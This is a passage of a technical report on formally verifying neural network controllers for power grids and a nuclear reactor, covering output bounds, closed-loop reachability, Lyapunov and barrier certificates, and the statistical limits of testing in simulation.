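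Chevalier and colleagues also derived a way to include the equations for power flow after the loss of a line, which the verifier needs to check N-1 security. They tested it only on a four-bus grid and a neural network with four units, without branching. In four of six tests the bound was too loose to show whether the neural network was safe, although an exact solver confirmed that it was safe in all six. The dispatch requirement in the three-line example is much easier to prove, because the flows follow from one subtraction.

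### Worst cases as part of training

Real grids follow the AC equations, in which power is a product of voltages and currents, so the constraints are no longer linear. A verifier can still enclose a product between flat surfaces. If *a* is at least *p* and *b* is at least *q*, then (a − p)(b − q) can't be negative, which gives

ab ≥ p·b + q·a − p·q.

Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure, known as the McCormick relaxation. It gets tighter as the ranges of *a* and *b* shrink.

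In October 2025, Giraud and colleagues used such bounds during training. The training algorithm normally penalises violations on the sampled load patterns. They added a penalty on CROWN's upper bound for the worst violation anywhere in the region, so that training would also reduce this bound. They tested this on grids of 57 to 793 buses, with networks of three layers and 75 to 250 units per layer. After training, they used α,β-CROWN in a binary search for the lowest violation threshold it could prove, and reported that threshold.

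The results below are for a network that predicts the voltage at every bus in the largest grid. A value of 0.05 means that a voltage is outside the permitted band by 5 percent of nominal voltage.

| Training | Worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| With the worst-case penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The DC-OPF solver found the actual maximum of the encoded problem, while α,β-CROWN ran out of time here and returned whatever bound it could prove, so the gap between 0.01 and 53 isn't comparable to the gaps in the DC study. A bound of 53 times nominal voltage almost certainly reflects the looseness of the method more than the behaviour of the network. For the same reason, much of the fall from 53 to 0.35 may come from the network being easier to bound, since its worst result on the test cases got larger. Giraud and colleagues instead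 interpret the fall as a sign that the network had learned the feasible region better. Under either interpretation, a reviewer can use a bound of 0.35 but not one of 53, though a voltage 35 percent outside its band would still be unacceptable.

The penalty increased this network's training time from 20 hours to 28. On the 57-bus grid, it reduced the proved worst overload of any line to zero. Giraud and colleagues think the remaining generator violations matter less, because operators can clamp a set-point to its limit but cannot directly clamp voltages and line flows, which follow from the physics.

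They also tried networks that predict generator set-points and leave the voltages to a conventional power-flow solver. These networks fit existing grid operation better but left more unproved. The verifier could prove limits only on the generator outputs and the voltages at generators, because bound propagation can't follow the solver's repeated approximations.

### The present limits of scale

| Study | Units in the network | Grid | Time |
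|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 400, all weights | 162 buses | No answer in 50 minutes |
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 400, 80 percent of weights zero | 162 buses | About 22 seconds |
| Venzke and colleagues | 150, 80 percent of weights zero | 9 to 300 buses | About 5 minutes on average |
| Chevalier and colleagues | 1,000 | 300 buses | 18 seconds on a GPU |
| Giraud and colleagues | 750 | 793 buses | Stopped at 300 seconds with a loose bound |

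The studies proved different properties on different computers, so their times can be compared only roughly. The annual verification competition provides a better comparison of tools. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven entered in July 2026, and α,β-CROWN came first (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

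The networks in the 2026 problems ranged from artificial test cases with as few as 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. No one can verify networks that large in general. Some of the properties for that classifier cover only a tiny region of inputs, in which a single pixel can change, and the organisers included problems that tools might fail to solve. The AC power-flow problems used networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and up to 402 inputs, with about ten minutes allowed for each problem on average. Their proposers chose the size of the region and the permitted violation so that a simple search for counterexamples failed. That is fair for a contest, but a safety case would have to take both values from the hazard analysis.

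Architecture affects how hard a network is to verify at least as much as size does. The competition's image transformers have only about 70,000 parameters because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. The language model that wrote rod commands in an earlier example has 360 million, around 5,000 times as many, and a proof about all its outputs is far from feasible. The load-following controller, with 1,249 parameters and four inputs, is among the easier networks to verify. A long-standing set of competition problems on aircraft collision avoidance uses networks with five inputs and about ten times as many parameters as the controller, and allows an average of under two minutes per problem.

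For nuclear use, making the verifier reliable may be harder than making it fast. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and one image benchmark includes known counterexamples in about 18 percent of its problems to catch unsound tools. Even so, one entrant states that its "property holds" answers are not proofs. Vibecheck, which came second, was written over two months by a coding assistant, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. A British inspector would probably want a great deal of evidence before relying on it.

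The second tool that ONR expects an independent team to use must differ substantially from the supplier's. The entry SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so an error in the library could affect both. PyRAT, the French tool in third place, encloses values in a different kind of shape and would be a more convincing second check.

### One decision at a time

If a verifier proves the output limit for the load-following controller, the network will never command rod withdrawal at a measured power between 101.5 and 120 percent. At 101.4 percent it may still withdraw the rods at full speed, and it may alternate between inserting and withdrawing them every second, because each command is acceptable by itself. The proof doesn't include the reactor, so it can't show how far power rises after the last withdrawal. It also doesn't cover a reading of 121 percent, which is just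 outside the chosen region.

The grid proofs go a little further because they include power-flow equations, but they describe a grid that has already settled. They also depend on how accurate those equations are. In Giraud and colleagues' largest case, the voltages predicted by the specially trained network implied loads that differed from the real ones by about 15 percent at a typical bus. Proving that the predicted voltages stay within 0.35 of their band therefore does not fully establish what voltages customers would get. Giraud and colleagues leave for future work the limits on how fast a generator may change its output, because these limits connect one decision to the next.

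A proof about single decisions covers a good part of what can go wrong with a dispatch controller, because the controller issues set-points every few minutes and the grid mostly settles in between. It covers less for a rod controller, which acts every second on a reactor that responds to its commands for hours.

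## Proving how controller and plant behave together

A controller can keep every command within its limits and still lose control of the plant. Take an invented plant whose deviation *x* from its target grows by 20 percent at each step unless the controller corrects it:

next x = 1.2x + u, where u = 1 − ReLU(0.5x + 1) + ReLU(0.5x − 1).

This two-unit network outputs −0.5x, cut off at −1 and 1, and a verifier would prove almost instantly that no command exceeds those limits. From x = 4, the deviation shrinks to 3.8, then 3.56, and is below 1 after eight steps. From x = 5.5, it grows to 5.6, then 5.72, and has passed 7 after eight steps, even though the network's command is in the right direction and at its limit throughout. Engineers have to analyse the closed loop over time to tell these cases apart.

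### Collisions that single-decision checks missed

The best-known real example is the set of aircraft networks in the verification competition, which come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up each manoeuvre in tables of about 2 gigabytes, too large for older avionics, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables. Once a second, one of the networks selects either no turn or a weak or strong turn left or right.

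Most research on these networks proved properties of single decisions, for example that the network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead asked whether the aircraft would avoid each other. They simplified the task by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still found encounters in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, and finding them usually took less than a minute of computing.

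In one case, the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the network turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a strong candidate for the cause.

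Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards. They round positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the network can receive only a finite number of inputs. For each group of collision states, they calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keep only the states in which the network would have chosen the turn that leads to the collision. They then repeat this step from the states they kept. If they reach the edge of the system's range, about ten nautical miles away, they have found an unsafe encounter and replay it with the original network. If they run out of states for every group, the rounded system is safe.

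Bak and Tran got such a proof when they restricted the protected aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They found another collision at speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second. The proof applies to a controller that rounds its inputs, so engineers would have to install the rounding as well as the networks. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so the proof could miss a collision between two checks. They say known methods could close this gap.

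Rounding the inputs could suit the load-following controller. If each of its four inputs can take only 100 values, there are 100 million combinations, and a computer can run a network with 1,249 weights on all of them. This would answer any question about the network's individual decisions. The closed loop is harder to check, because what happens next also depends on xenon and other quantities that are not inputs to the network.

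### Reachability, step by step

Reachability analysis usually runs forwards. For each moment, it calculates a set containing every state the plant could be in, and checks that no set includes an unsafe state. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to ACAS Xu.

1. Start with a box of possible plant states and the command now in force.
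2. Enclose everything the plant could do under that command until the next decision, and check this enclosure for unsafe states.
3. Bound the network's outputs over the starting box, and list the commands it could choose.
4. Pair the box of states at the end of the period with each of those commands, and repeat.

The network part uses the bounding methods from the previous section. The plant part uses *validated simulation*, which despite its name is a form of proof. It calculates a box that is guaranteed to contain the exact solution from every starting state, whereas an ordinary simulator follows one trajectory and makes a small error at every step.

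Suppose the coolant is *x* degrees too warm and cools at *x* degrees per minute, with *x* now between 0.9 and 1. To bound *x* after 0.1 minutes, we first guess that it stays between 0.8 and 1 throughout. Within that range, *x* can't rise and can fall by at most 0.1 in that time, so the guess is consistent, and a theorem then proves it correct. Next, we take one ordinary integration step, which multiplies *x* by 0.9 and gives a range of 0.81 to 0.9. The error of that step is half the squared time step multiplied by the second derivative of *x*, which here equals *x* itself. Since *x* stays between 0.8 and 1, the error is between 0.004 and 0.005. Adding it gives a range of 0.814 to 0.905, which contains the true range of 0.8144 to 0.9048. The ordinary step alone would have missed the upper end of the true range.

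### Why the bounds grow

The two-unit example from the start of this section also shows how reachability can fail. If *x* starts between −1 and 1, the true next value is 0.7*x*, which lies between −0.7 and 0.7. A tool that bounds the two terms separately puts 1.2*x* between −1.2 and 1.2 and *u* between −0.5 and 0.5, so it bounds the next *x* between −1.7 and 1.7. This range is too wide because it ignores that *u* always opposes *x*. After four steps the bound is about 6.4, beyond the point at which the plant runs away, while the true deviation is at most 0.24.

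Boxes cause a similar loss in several dimensions. If two variables rise and fall together, their possible values form a thin diagonal strip, but the smallest box around the strip also contains two corners that the plant can't reach. The next step starts from the whole box and adds its own error. Discrete commands also multiply the number of boxes. With five possible turns, one box could become about 95 trillion after 20 decisions. Clavière and colleagues merged neighbouring boxes so that at most five remained, one per command, but each merger adds more unreachable states.

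They kept the errors down by dividing the possible starting states into small cells. For two aircraft at the same altitude, flying at 700 and 600 feet per second, they used 198,764 cells and split any that couldn't be proved safe up to two more times. The analysis took about 12 days and proved the networks safe for 90.3 percent of the starting states. It found no proof for the other 9.7 percent, though the aircraft wouldn't necessarily collide from those states. Most of the difficulty came from intruders approaching from the front left or front right, where the proof covered only about 75 percent of starting states.

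In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used star sets, which record linear relations between variables instead of a separate range for each, so a thin diagonal strip of possible states isn't widened into a box. They chose ten collision courses with uncertain starting positions and proved all ten safe, including seven in which the intruder aircraft approaches from the side.

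| Analysis of the ACAS Xu networks | Encounters covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clavière and colleagues | Same altitude, one fixed speed for each aircraft, for 20 seconds | 90.3 percent of starting states proved safe |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Ten chosen collision courses at the same altitude | All proved safe |
| Bak and Tran | All speeds in the operating range | Unsafe encounters found |
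| Bak and Tran | Protected aircraft at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second | Proved safe with rounded inputs and one check per second |

These results are consistent with one another. Many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, a combination outside the single pair of speeds covered by the 12-day proof. Someone who read only that the networks had passed ten closed-loop proofs could easily overestimate what had been proved, and a safety case for a reactor can mislead its readers in the same way if its proofs cover only convenient power levels.

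Tool builders are still working on the trade-off between precision and scalability. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that highly precise reachability methods scale poorly. It combines forward and backward analysis to ease the problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound, the case-splitting method from the previous section, to nonlinear closed loops.

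Backward analysis can also start from the states engineers want to reach. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, calculate states from which some sequence of commands leads safely to a target, then train a network to steer through them. The sets guarantee that a good command exists, but not that the network will choose it. To support the claim that it will, Xu and colleagues use a statistical test on sampled runs, which they call "formal verification with conformal prediction". The test gives a probability, so a reviewer shouldn't accept it as a formal guarantee in the sense used here.

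### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A reachability proof covers only the steps it calculates. To cover unlimited time, engineers look for a quantity that meets a required condition at every step.

A Lyapunov function *V* gives each plant state a number, rather like stored energy. It must meet two conditions in some region around the target.

- *V* is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
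- From any other state in the region, *V* is lower after the next step.

If both hold, the plant runs downhill towards the target, much as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. (For continuous quantities and a continuous controller, these conditions are enough for the plant to converge. A controller that switches abruptly needs a slightly stronger condition, such as a minimum decrease.)

For the two-unit example, *V* = *x*² works. If *x* is between 0 and 2, the next value is 0.7*x*, so *V* falls by 51 percent. If *x* is between 2 and 5, the next value is 1.2*x* − 1, which is positive and smaller than *x*, so *V* falls again. Negative values behave symmetrically. At *x* = 5 the next value is also 5, so the second condition fails. As long as the plant behaves like its equation, the proof therefore covers any starting deviation smaller than 5, and it correctly excludes 5.5.

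When the plant has several state variables, the region that a tool has checked is often a box, while the states with equal *V* form curves such as ellipses. A plant that starts near a corner could leave the box while *V* is still falling, and the tool has not checked what happens outside. The guarantee therefore covers only the largest set of the form "*V* is at most *c*" that fits inside the box, and this set can be much smaller than the box.

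A barrier certificate *B* shows that the plant stays out of trouble, without showing that it settles down. It has three conditions.

- *B* is zero or negative at every permitted starting state.
- *B* is positive at every unsafe state.
- If *B* is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative after the next step.

Suppose deviations up to 3 are permitted at the start and deviations of 4.5 or more are unsafe. Then B = x² − 16, where x is the deviation, is a barrier certificate. B is at most −7 for permitted starting deviations and at least 4.25 for unsafe ones. From any deviation up to 4, the next is at most 3.8, where B is −1.56, so the deviation can never cross 4. A certificate like this would suit the reactor's 105 percent power limit, but proving that power settles within 1 point of demand needs a Lyapunov function. For a real reactor, the proof also has to cover the time between decisions.

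The earlier toy car example uses the same idea, and Prebet and colleagues call the condition that holds at every step an invariant. Most network verifiers can check the car's commands because the condition on them is linear. Realistic conditions contain products of variables and many parts joined by "and" and "or", which ordinary verifiers don't accept, so the researchers built their own tool to check them.

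### Learning a certificate and checking it

Engineers can train a second network to represent *V* or *B* instead of guessing the function by hand. For a Lyapunov function, they sample plant states, calculate the next state under the controller, and penalise the second network wherever its output does not decrease from one state to the next. A verifier then searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and train again.

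The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the certificate is trained, because a badly trained one fails the final check. However, if no certificate has passed after a hundred rounds, the engineers don't know whether the controller is unsafe or the search was poor.

The check is much like the proofs in the previous section, but it must also bound the plant's next state. For the two-unit example with deviations from 0.1 to 4, splitting the range into two pieces is enough. Between 0.1 and 2, the deviation changes in one step by −0.3x, which lies between −0.6 and −0.03. Between 2 and 4, it changes by 0.2x − 1, which lies between −0.6 and −0.2. The change is always negative and the next deviation stays positive, so *V* falls throughout.

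The piece from 0 to 0.1 is hard for an automatic tool because the decrease is extremely small close to the target, and any looseness in the bounds hides it. Engineers therefore often leave out a small zone around the target and prove only that the plant reaches the zone. They need a separate argument that the plant stays nearby, often based on a linear approximation of the closed loop.

Earlier work often used SMT solvers, general-purpose tools that search for values satisfying a logical formula, to check certificates that are themselves neural networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead uses linear bounds and repeatedly splits the state space, and reports that this is much faster and handles much larger networks. A *control* barrier function requires only that some available command keep the plant safe. This is useful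 for a live filter (see the section on runtime limits), but a proof about the installed controller has to show that the network's own command keeps the plant safe.

| Type of proof | States covered | Duration covered |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outputs | The stated range of inputs | One decision |
| Reachability | The chosen starting set | The steps calculated, or unlimited if a later set fits inside an earlier one |
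| Lyapunov function | The largest level set inside the checked region | Unlimited |
| Barrier certificate | States where *B* is zero or negative | Unlimited |

A certificate's guarantee for unlimited time applies to the equations that model the plant. In a reactor, fuel burns up and equipment wears, so the certificate holds only while the plant's parameters stay within the range that the proof allowed for.

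### Stability from the form of the network

On a power grid, engineers can sometimes choose the Lyapunov function before they train anything. Let ωᵢ be the frequency deviation at generator *i*, Mᵢ its inertia and Dᵢ its natural damping. Let uᵢ be the power that a neural controller there removes from the grid in response to the local frequency. Take *V* as the sum of the kinetic energies ½Mᵢωᵢ² and the energy associated with the angle differences across the lines. Power that flows from one generator to another moves energy around within this sum but doesn't change the total. For a grid whose generation and load balance at the normal frequency,

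rate of change of V = −Σ (Dᵢωᵢ² + ωᵢuᵢ(ωᵢ)).

The damping terms can only reduce *V*. The control terms also reduce it if each controller removes power when the frequency is high and adds power when it is low. After a lasting change in load, the grid settles at a slightly different frequency, and the same argument works only if uᵢ, the power each controller removes, rises with frequency everywhere.

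Engineers can build this into the network. They give it only the local frequency as input and restrict its weights so that its output passes through zero and never slopes downwards. For high frequencies, such a network might compute

u(ω) = 100·ReLU(ω) + 300·ReLU(ω − 0.2) megawatts, with ω in hertz.

The controller removes 10 MW at a frequency deviation of 0.1 Hz and 60 MW at 0.3 Hz. Training can change the slopes and the point at which the response gets steeper, but it can't make the controller respond in the wrong direction. Every network of this form keeps the grid stable in the model, so nobody has to run a verifier after each retraining. That makes this form attractive for a grid whose controllers change often.

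The proof also works for any number of generators, but it assumes a simple grid model in which lines have no resistance, voltages stay constant, neighbouring generators never drift 90 degrees apart, and controllers act continuously and without delay. It does not establish how far the frequency falls before it recovers. A stable controller might still let the frequency drop below 48.8 Hz, the level at which relays in Britain start to disconnect customers.

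Delay matters because a digital controller can respond in the right direction but too strongly. Suppose an inverter (the electronics that connect a solar farm to the grid) lowers the local voltage by 0.5 percent for each unit of reactive power it absorbs. At each step, its controller makes it absorb *s* more units for each percent of excess voltage, which multiplies the voltage error by 1 − 0.5*s*. The system is stable only if *s* is between 0 and 4. With *s* = 5, an excess of 2 percent becomes a shortfall of 3 percent, then an excess of 4.5 percent.

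So a design for voltage control needs an upper limit on the neural network's slope, and this limit depends on the grid. With s = 3, one inverter halves the error at each step. If a neighbour installs an identical one on the same connection, the two together multiply the error by −2, and the voltage swings grow at each step. Proofs for whole distribution networks use a matrix of such sensitivities, normally from a linear approximation that ignores losses. The owner of an inverter can't check the result without knowing what else is connected.

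Reactors don't have such a convenient energy function. Because xenon can shift power around the core, a rule such as "always insert rods when power is high" doesn't guarantee stability.

### Certified imitation of a predictive controller

An alternative is to train the network to imitate a controller that already has a proof. In robust model-predictive control, the optimiser plans with limits slightly tighter than the real ones, so that disturbances up to a stated size can't push the plant over a real limit. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) treats the network's imitation error as one more disturbance. If the network's command always stays within a chosen distance ε of the optimiser's, the optimiser's guarantees still hold when the network controls the plant.

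Such a margin might have helped the networks described in the requirements section stay within the reactor's axial-offset limit. They broke that limit even though the controller they imitated never did. A later section describes another network that imitates a controller, this one for cooling at CERN.

The difficulty is to bound the error at states that aren't in the training data. Alsmeier and colleagues use Lipschitz constants, which limit how steeply a function can change. Their example is a simulated chemical reactor (not a nuclear one), with four concentrations as its state and the feed concentration of one chemical as the command. They allowed an error of 0.01 at the training points. Within a distance *d* of such a point, the optimiser's command changes by at most 3.15*d* and the network's by at most 3.5*d*, so

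error ≤ 0.01 + 6.65d.

To keep this below ε = 0.05, every state needs a training point within about 0.006. That took 6,417,883 training points.

The resulting network has three inner layers of 32 units. On the same computer, it took an average of 0.59 milliseconds per decision, compared with 20.73 for the optimiser. In 100 simulated runs totalling 16,000 decisions, neither controller broke a limit, and the network's largest error was about 0.0009. The speed hardly matters for this plant, because the controller has 30 seconds for each decision. It matters more in the researchers' other example, a drone that needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. The optimiser took up to 214 milliseconds in that example, and the network took at most 2.

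The theorem is sound, but for this reactor some of its conditions rest on empirical evidence, so the word "certified" in the title needs some care. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced the network's Lipschitz constant during training and calculated it from the weights, so that part is proven. But they estimated the optimiser's constant from 10,000 sampled states. If its true value were twice as high, the calculation above would give an error bound of about 0.07, more than the design allows. They also used samples to estimate the set of states in which the optimiser has a solution. Finally, each state needs a nearby training point in the same smooth piece of the optimiser's response, and they acknowledge that dense sampling alone doesn't ensure this. The tiny errors in the test runs suggest that the conditions probably hold with some margin.

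The safety margin also makes the drone's optimiser more cautious, and the network acquires this caution along with the guarantee. The optimiser plans 30 steps ahead, and the possible effect of the errors grows at each step. By the last step, the tightened limits have removed about 31 percent of the permitted altitude range and 37 percent of the velocity range.

### How large a plant these proofs can handle

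Researchers in this field usually measure a plant's size by its number of state variables, or state dimension. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round of a friendly competition between tools for closed-loop proofs. Typical test problems for these tools have between two and about a dozen state variables. A quadrotor is at the upper end, with three variables each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate.

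The reactor and grid figures in the table below are rough counts for invented plants. The simplest useful model of the load-following reactor has one variable for power, six for groups of delayed neutrons, two for temperatures, two for iodine and xenon, and one for rod position.

| Plant model | State variables |
|---|---|
| Chemical reactor in Alsmeier and colleagues | 4 |
| Aircraft encounter in Clavière and colleagues | 5 |
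| Aircraft encounter in Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | 9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 |
| Reactor as a single point | 12 |
| Core divided into 1,000 cells, iodine and xenon only | 2,000 |
| Grid with 50 generators, angle and speed only | 100 |
| Grid with 50 generators, including their usual controls | About 500 |

The single-point reactor is hard to verify mainly because of the time scales involved. Xenon takes about a day to work through its cycle, and a controller that acts once a second makes 86,400 decisions in a day. The ACAS Xu proof covered only 20. Reachability bounds would almost certainly become useless long before the end of a xenon cycle. The model also mixes processes that take a fraction of a second with others that take hours, which makes validated simulation slow.

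*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, lists reachability among the computationally scalable methods, but Xu and colleagues write that its practical scalability to large systems and long durations "remains limited". Both descriptions are fair, because the survey is comparing reachability with checking every possible behaviour, which is impossible for continuous plants. Anyone planning a reactor proof should go by Xu and colleagues' description.

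Certified imitation has the same problem, because the number of training points it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. The chemical reactor needed about 50 points per dimension, so a ten-variable plant would need around 10¹⁷ points at the same density. At 20 milliseconds per point, one processor would take about 70 million years to calculate the optimiser's answers.

Proving how a controller and a realistic plant behave together is out of reach when the plant model is detailed. Proofs for grid frequency control don't get harder as the grid grows, but they rely on a simplified model and a very restricted controller.

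There is still a good case for small verified controllers. In a proof about the next ten minutes, engineers can treat slow or complicated effects as a disturbance of limited size and prove that the controller copes with any disturbance within the limit. For the load-following controller, the plant model might then need only power, two temperatures and rod position, with xenon and delayed neutrons allowed to push power up or down within a stated range. Current tools can handle a problem of roughly this size, especially with a network of 64 units. A barrier certificate could then replace the informal argument that power coasts up by at most 3 points.

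With a simplified model like this, the safety proof depends heavily on whether the disturbance limit is correct. In the two-unit example, the barrier at a deviation of 4 holds if outside disturbances add at most 0.2 per step. If engineers measure disturbances of 0.3 on the plant, the plant could drift past 4 and the certificate no longer applies. They could still prove safety with a barrier at 3.5 if the plant can operate within that smaller range.

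## Testing in simulation and why a passed catalogue does not prove the absence of failure

Engineers can simulate plant models that are too detailed for a proof. For example, no present tool can bound the behaviour of a core model with 2,000 variables over a whole xenon cycle, but engineers can run the load-following controller on such a model as often as they like. Much of the evidence about a neural controller therefore comes from a simulation catalogue. A builder who reports that the controller passed could mean any of three things.

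- No failure occurred in these runs.
- For manoeuvres drawn at random in a stated way, the chance of failure is below some figure *p*, with a stated confidence.
- No failure can occur anywhere in the operating envelope.

A passed catalogue shows that none of its runs failed. It can also support an upper limit on the probability of failure if the engineers drew the scenarios at random from the mix of conditions the plant will meet in service. It can't show that the whole operating envelope is free of failures unless the engineers also have a bound on how much the outcome can change between neighbouring runs.

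### Covering the gaps between runs

Suppose six numbers describe each manoeuvre of the illustrative controller: the initial power, the size and speed of the change in demand, the coolant temperature, the xenon level and the age of the fuel. Engineers scale each number to run from 0 to 1, divide each scale into ten equal parts, and simulate the midpoint of every combination. That takes a million (10⁶) runs. In the worst run, power peaks at 103.4 percent, 1.6 percentage points below the 105 percent limit.

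Every manoeuvre in the envelope is now within 0.05 of a simulated one on each scale. Suppose also that peak power changes by at most *L* points per unit along any one scale. Then the peak of an unsimulated manoeuvre can exceed that of its nearest simulated neighbour by at most

6 × 0.05 × *L* = 0.3*L*.

If *L* is 5, this comes to 1.5 points, so no manoeuvre goes above 104.9 percent. The million runs and the bound on *L* together prove this for that simulator.

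But six numbers are rarely enough. Sensor error, signal delay, rod position, and the size, speed and timing of a second change in demand bring the total to twelve, and testing ten values of each then takes a trillion runs. Beja-Battais and colleagues simulated two days of load-following in about 20 seconds on one processor core. At that speed, a manoeuvre of 17.5 hours takes about 7 seconds. A million such runs would take one core twelve weeks, and a trillion would take about 230,000 years.

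The bound on *L* is also hard to obtain. The steepest change between neighbouring runs is only an estimate of *L*, since a steeper one may lie between them. Engineers can calculate a true bound by following a small difference through the closed loop, but the bound grows quickly. If the calculation allows the difference to grow by 1 percent a second, it is about 390 times larger after ten minutes. The real loop may well damp such differences, but engineers would have to prove that it does, which requires the closed-loop proof they couldn't do.

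For some systems no finite *L* exists. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, rule out continuity assumptions for software because a digital system can respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs. A ReLU network is an exception, because its output has no jumps and engineers can bound its steepness from its weights. But a rod drive that moves in fixed steps, or a gate that switches to a backup controller, reintroduces jumps.

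### The zero-failure bound

A limit on the failure probability takes far fewer runs, and their number doesn't depend on how many inputs describe a manoeuvre. Suppose the controller fails on a fraction *p* of manoeuvres and every run is an independent random draw. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

*p* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

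Here, "95 percent confidence" means that if the true failure probability were above this limit, fewer than one catalogue in twenty would pass without a failure. The controller does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit, because the calculation ignores everything the engineers knew beforehand. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives the 46,000 tests for a trip that is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

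The illustrative controller and its gate must not let power reach the trip level in more than 2 of 100,000 manoeuvres. To support that figure at 95 percent confidence, engineers need about 150,000 runs without a failure. With 2,000 such runs, they can claim only that the failure probability is below 0.15 percent. At 500 manoeuvres a year, that bound allows up to 0.75 excursions to the trip level a year, 75 times the permitted 0.01.

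A failure doesn't have to end the test. If the engineers planned for failures in advance and keep the same network, they can accept a few in a longer test.

| Failures in the test | Runs needed to support 2 in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 237,000 |
| 2 | 315,000 |

Testers can't keep adding runs until the result looks good enough, because a test that stops only at a favourable moment will pass too many bad controllers. If they retrain the network to remove a failure, the count of runs goes back to zero.

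On a real reactor, 150,000 manoeuvres of 17.5 hours would take 300 years. Testing in other units, such as whole days, would take just as long, because the permitted rate is 0.01 a year and 3 divided by 0.01 is 300. On a simulator as fast as the one Beja-Battais and colleagues used, the same test takes about 13 days on one core, so the number of runs is practical for this controller. It is much harder to show that the runs are independent and resemble real operation, and that the simulator is accurate enough (discussed in the next section).

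### The classic limits

Software engineers worked through this arithmetic long before anyone proposed using neural networks to operate control rods. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied it to requirements for aircraft. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

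Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as the programmers removed the first six bugs. According to the fitted trend, the program would reach the aircraft requirement once they had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

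Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. The remaining ones rarely cause failures, so removing each of them improves reliability only slightly. In their example, a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total time on test rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Reliability therefore increased less than fourfold while total test time increased nearly twelvefold. In other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

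They also warn that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, so confidence in the repaired version has to come from running it for a long time without trouble. This applies even more to a retrained neural controller.

Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". The standards only partly reflect this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

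The worst of these results do not apply to the load-following controller, for two reasons. First, its target of 0.01 challenges a year is about one in a million per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. The target can be this modest only because a separate trip provides the other factor of 10,000. Second, Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. In their table, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test needs only 1.32 years of testing for the one-in-a-billion requirement. They regard such systems as outside their subject, but a reactor that changes power once or twice a day is close to this case.

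### What prior evidence can save

The zero-failure bound treats a controller with a proof behind it exactly like one that came out of training yesterday. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor take credit for earlier evidence without having to invent a complete set of prior probabilities. The assessor states one number, such as a confidence θ that the controller never fails in the envelope. The method then puts the remaining doubt where it does most harm, on a controller whose failure probability is just above the target *p*, because that is the kind of bad controller most likely to survive the tests. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the controller meets the target is at least

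θ / (θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−*np*)).

For the target of 2 in 100,000, this gives the following numbers.

| Confidence before testing that the controller never fails | Clean runs needed for 95 percent confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 257,000 |
| 50 percent | 147,000 |
| 90 percent | 37,000 |
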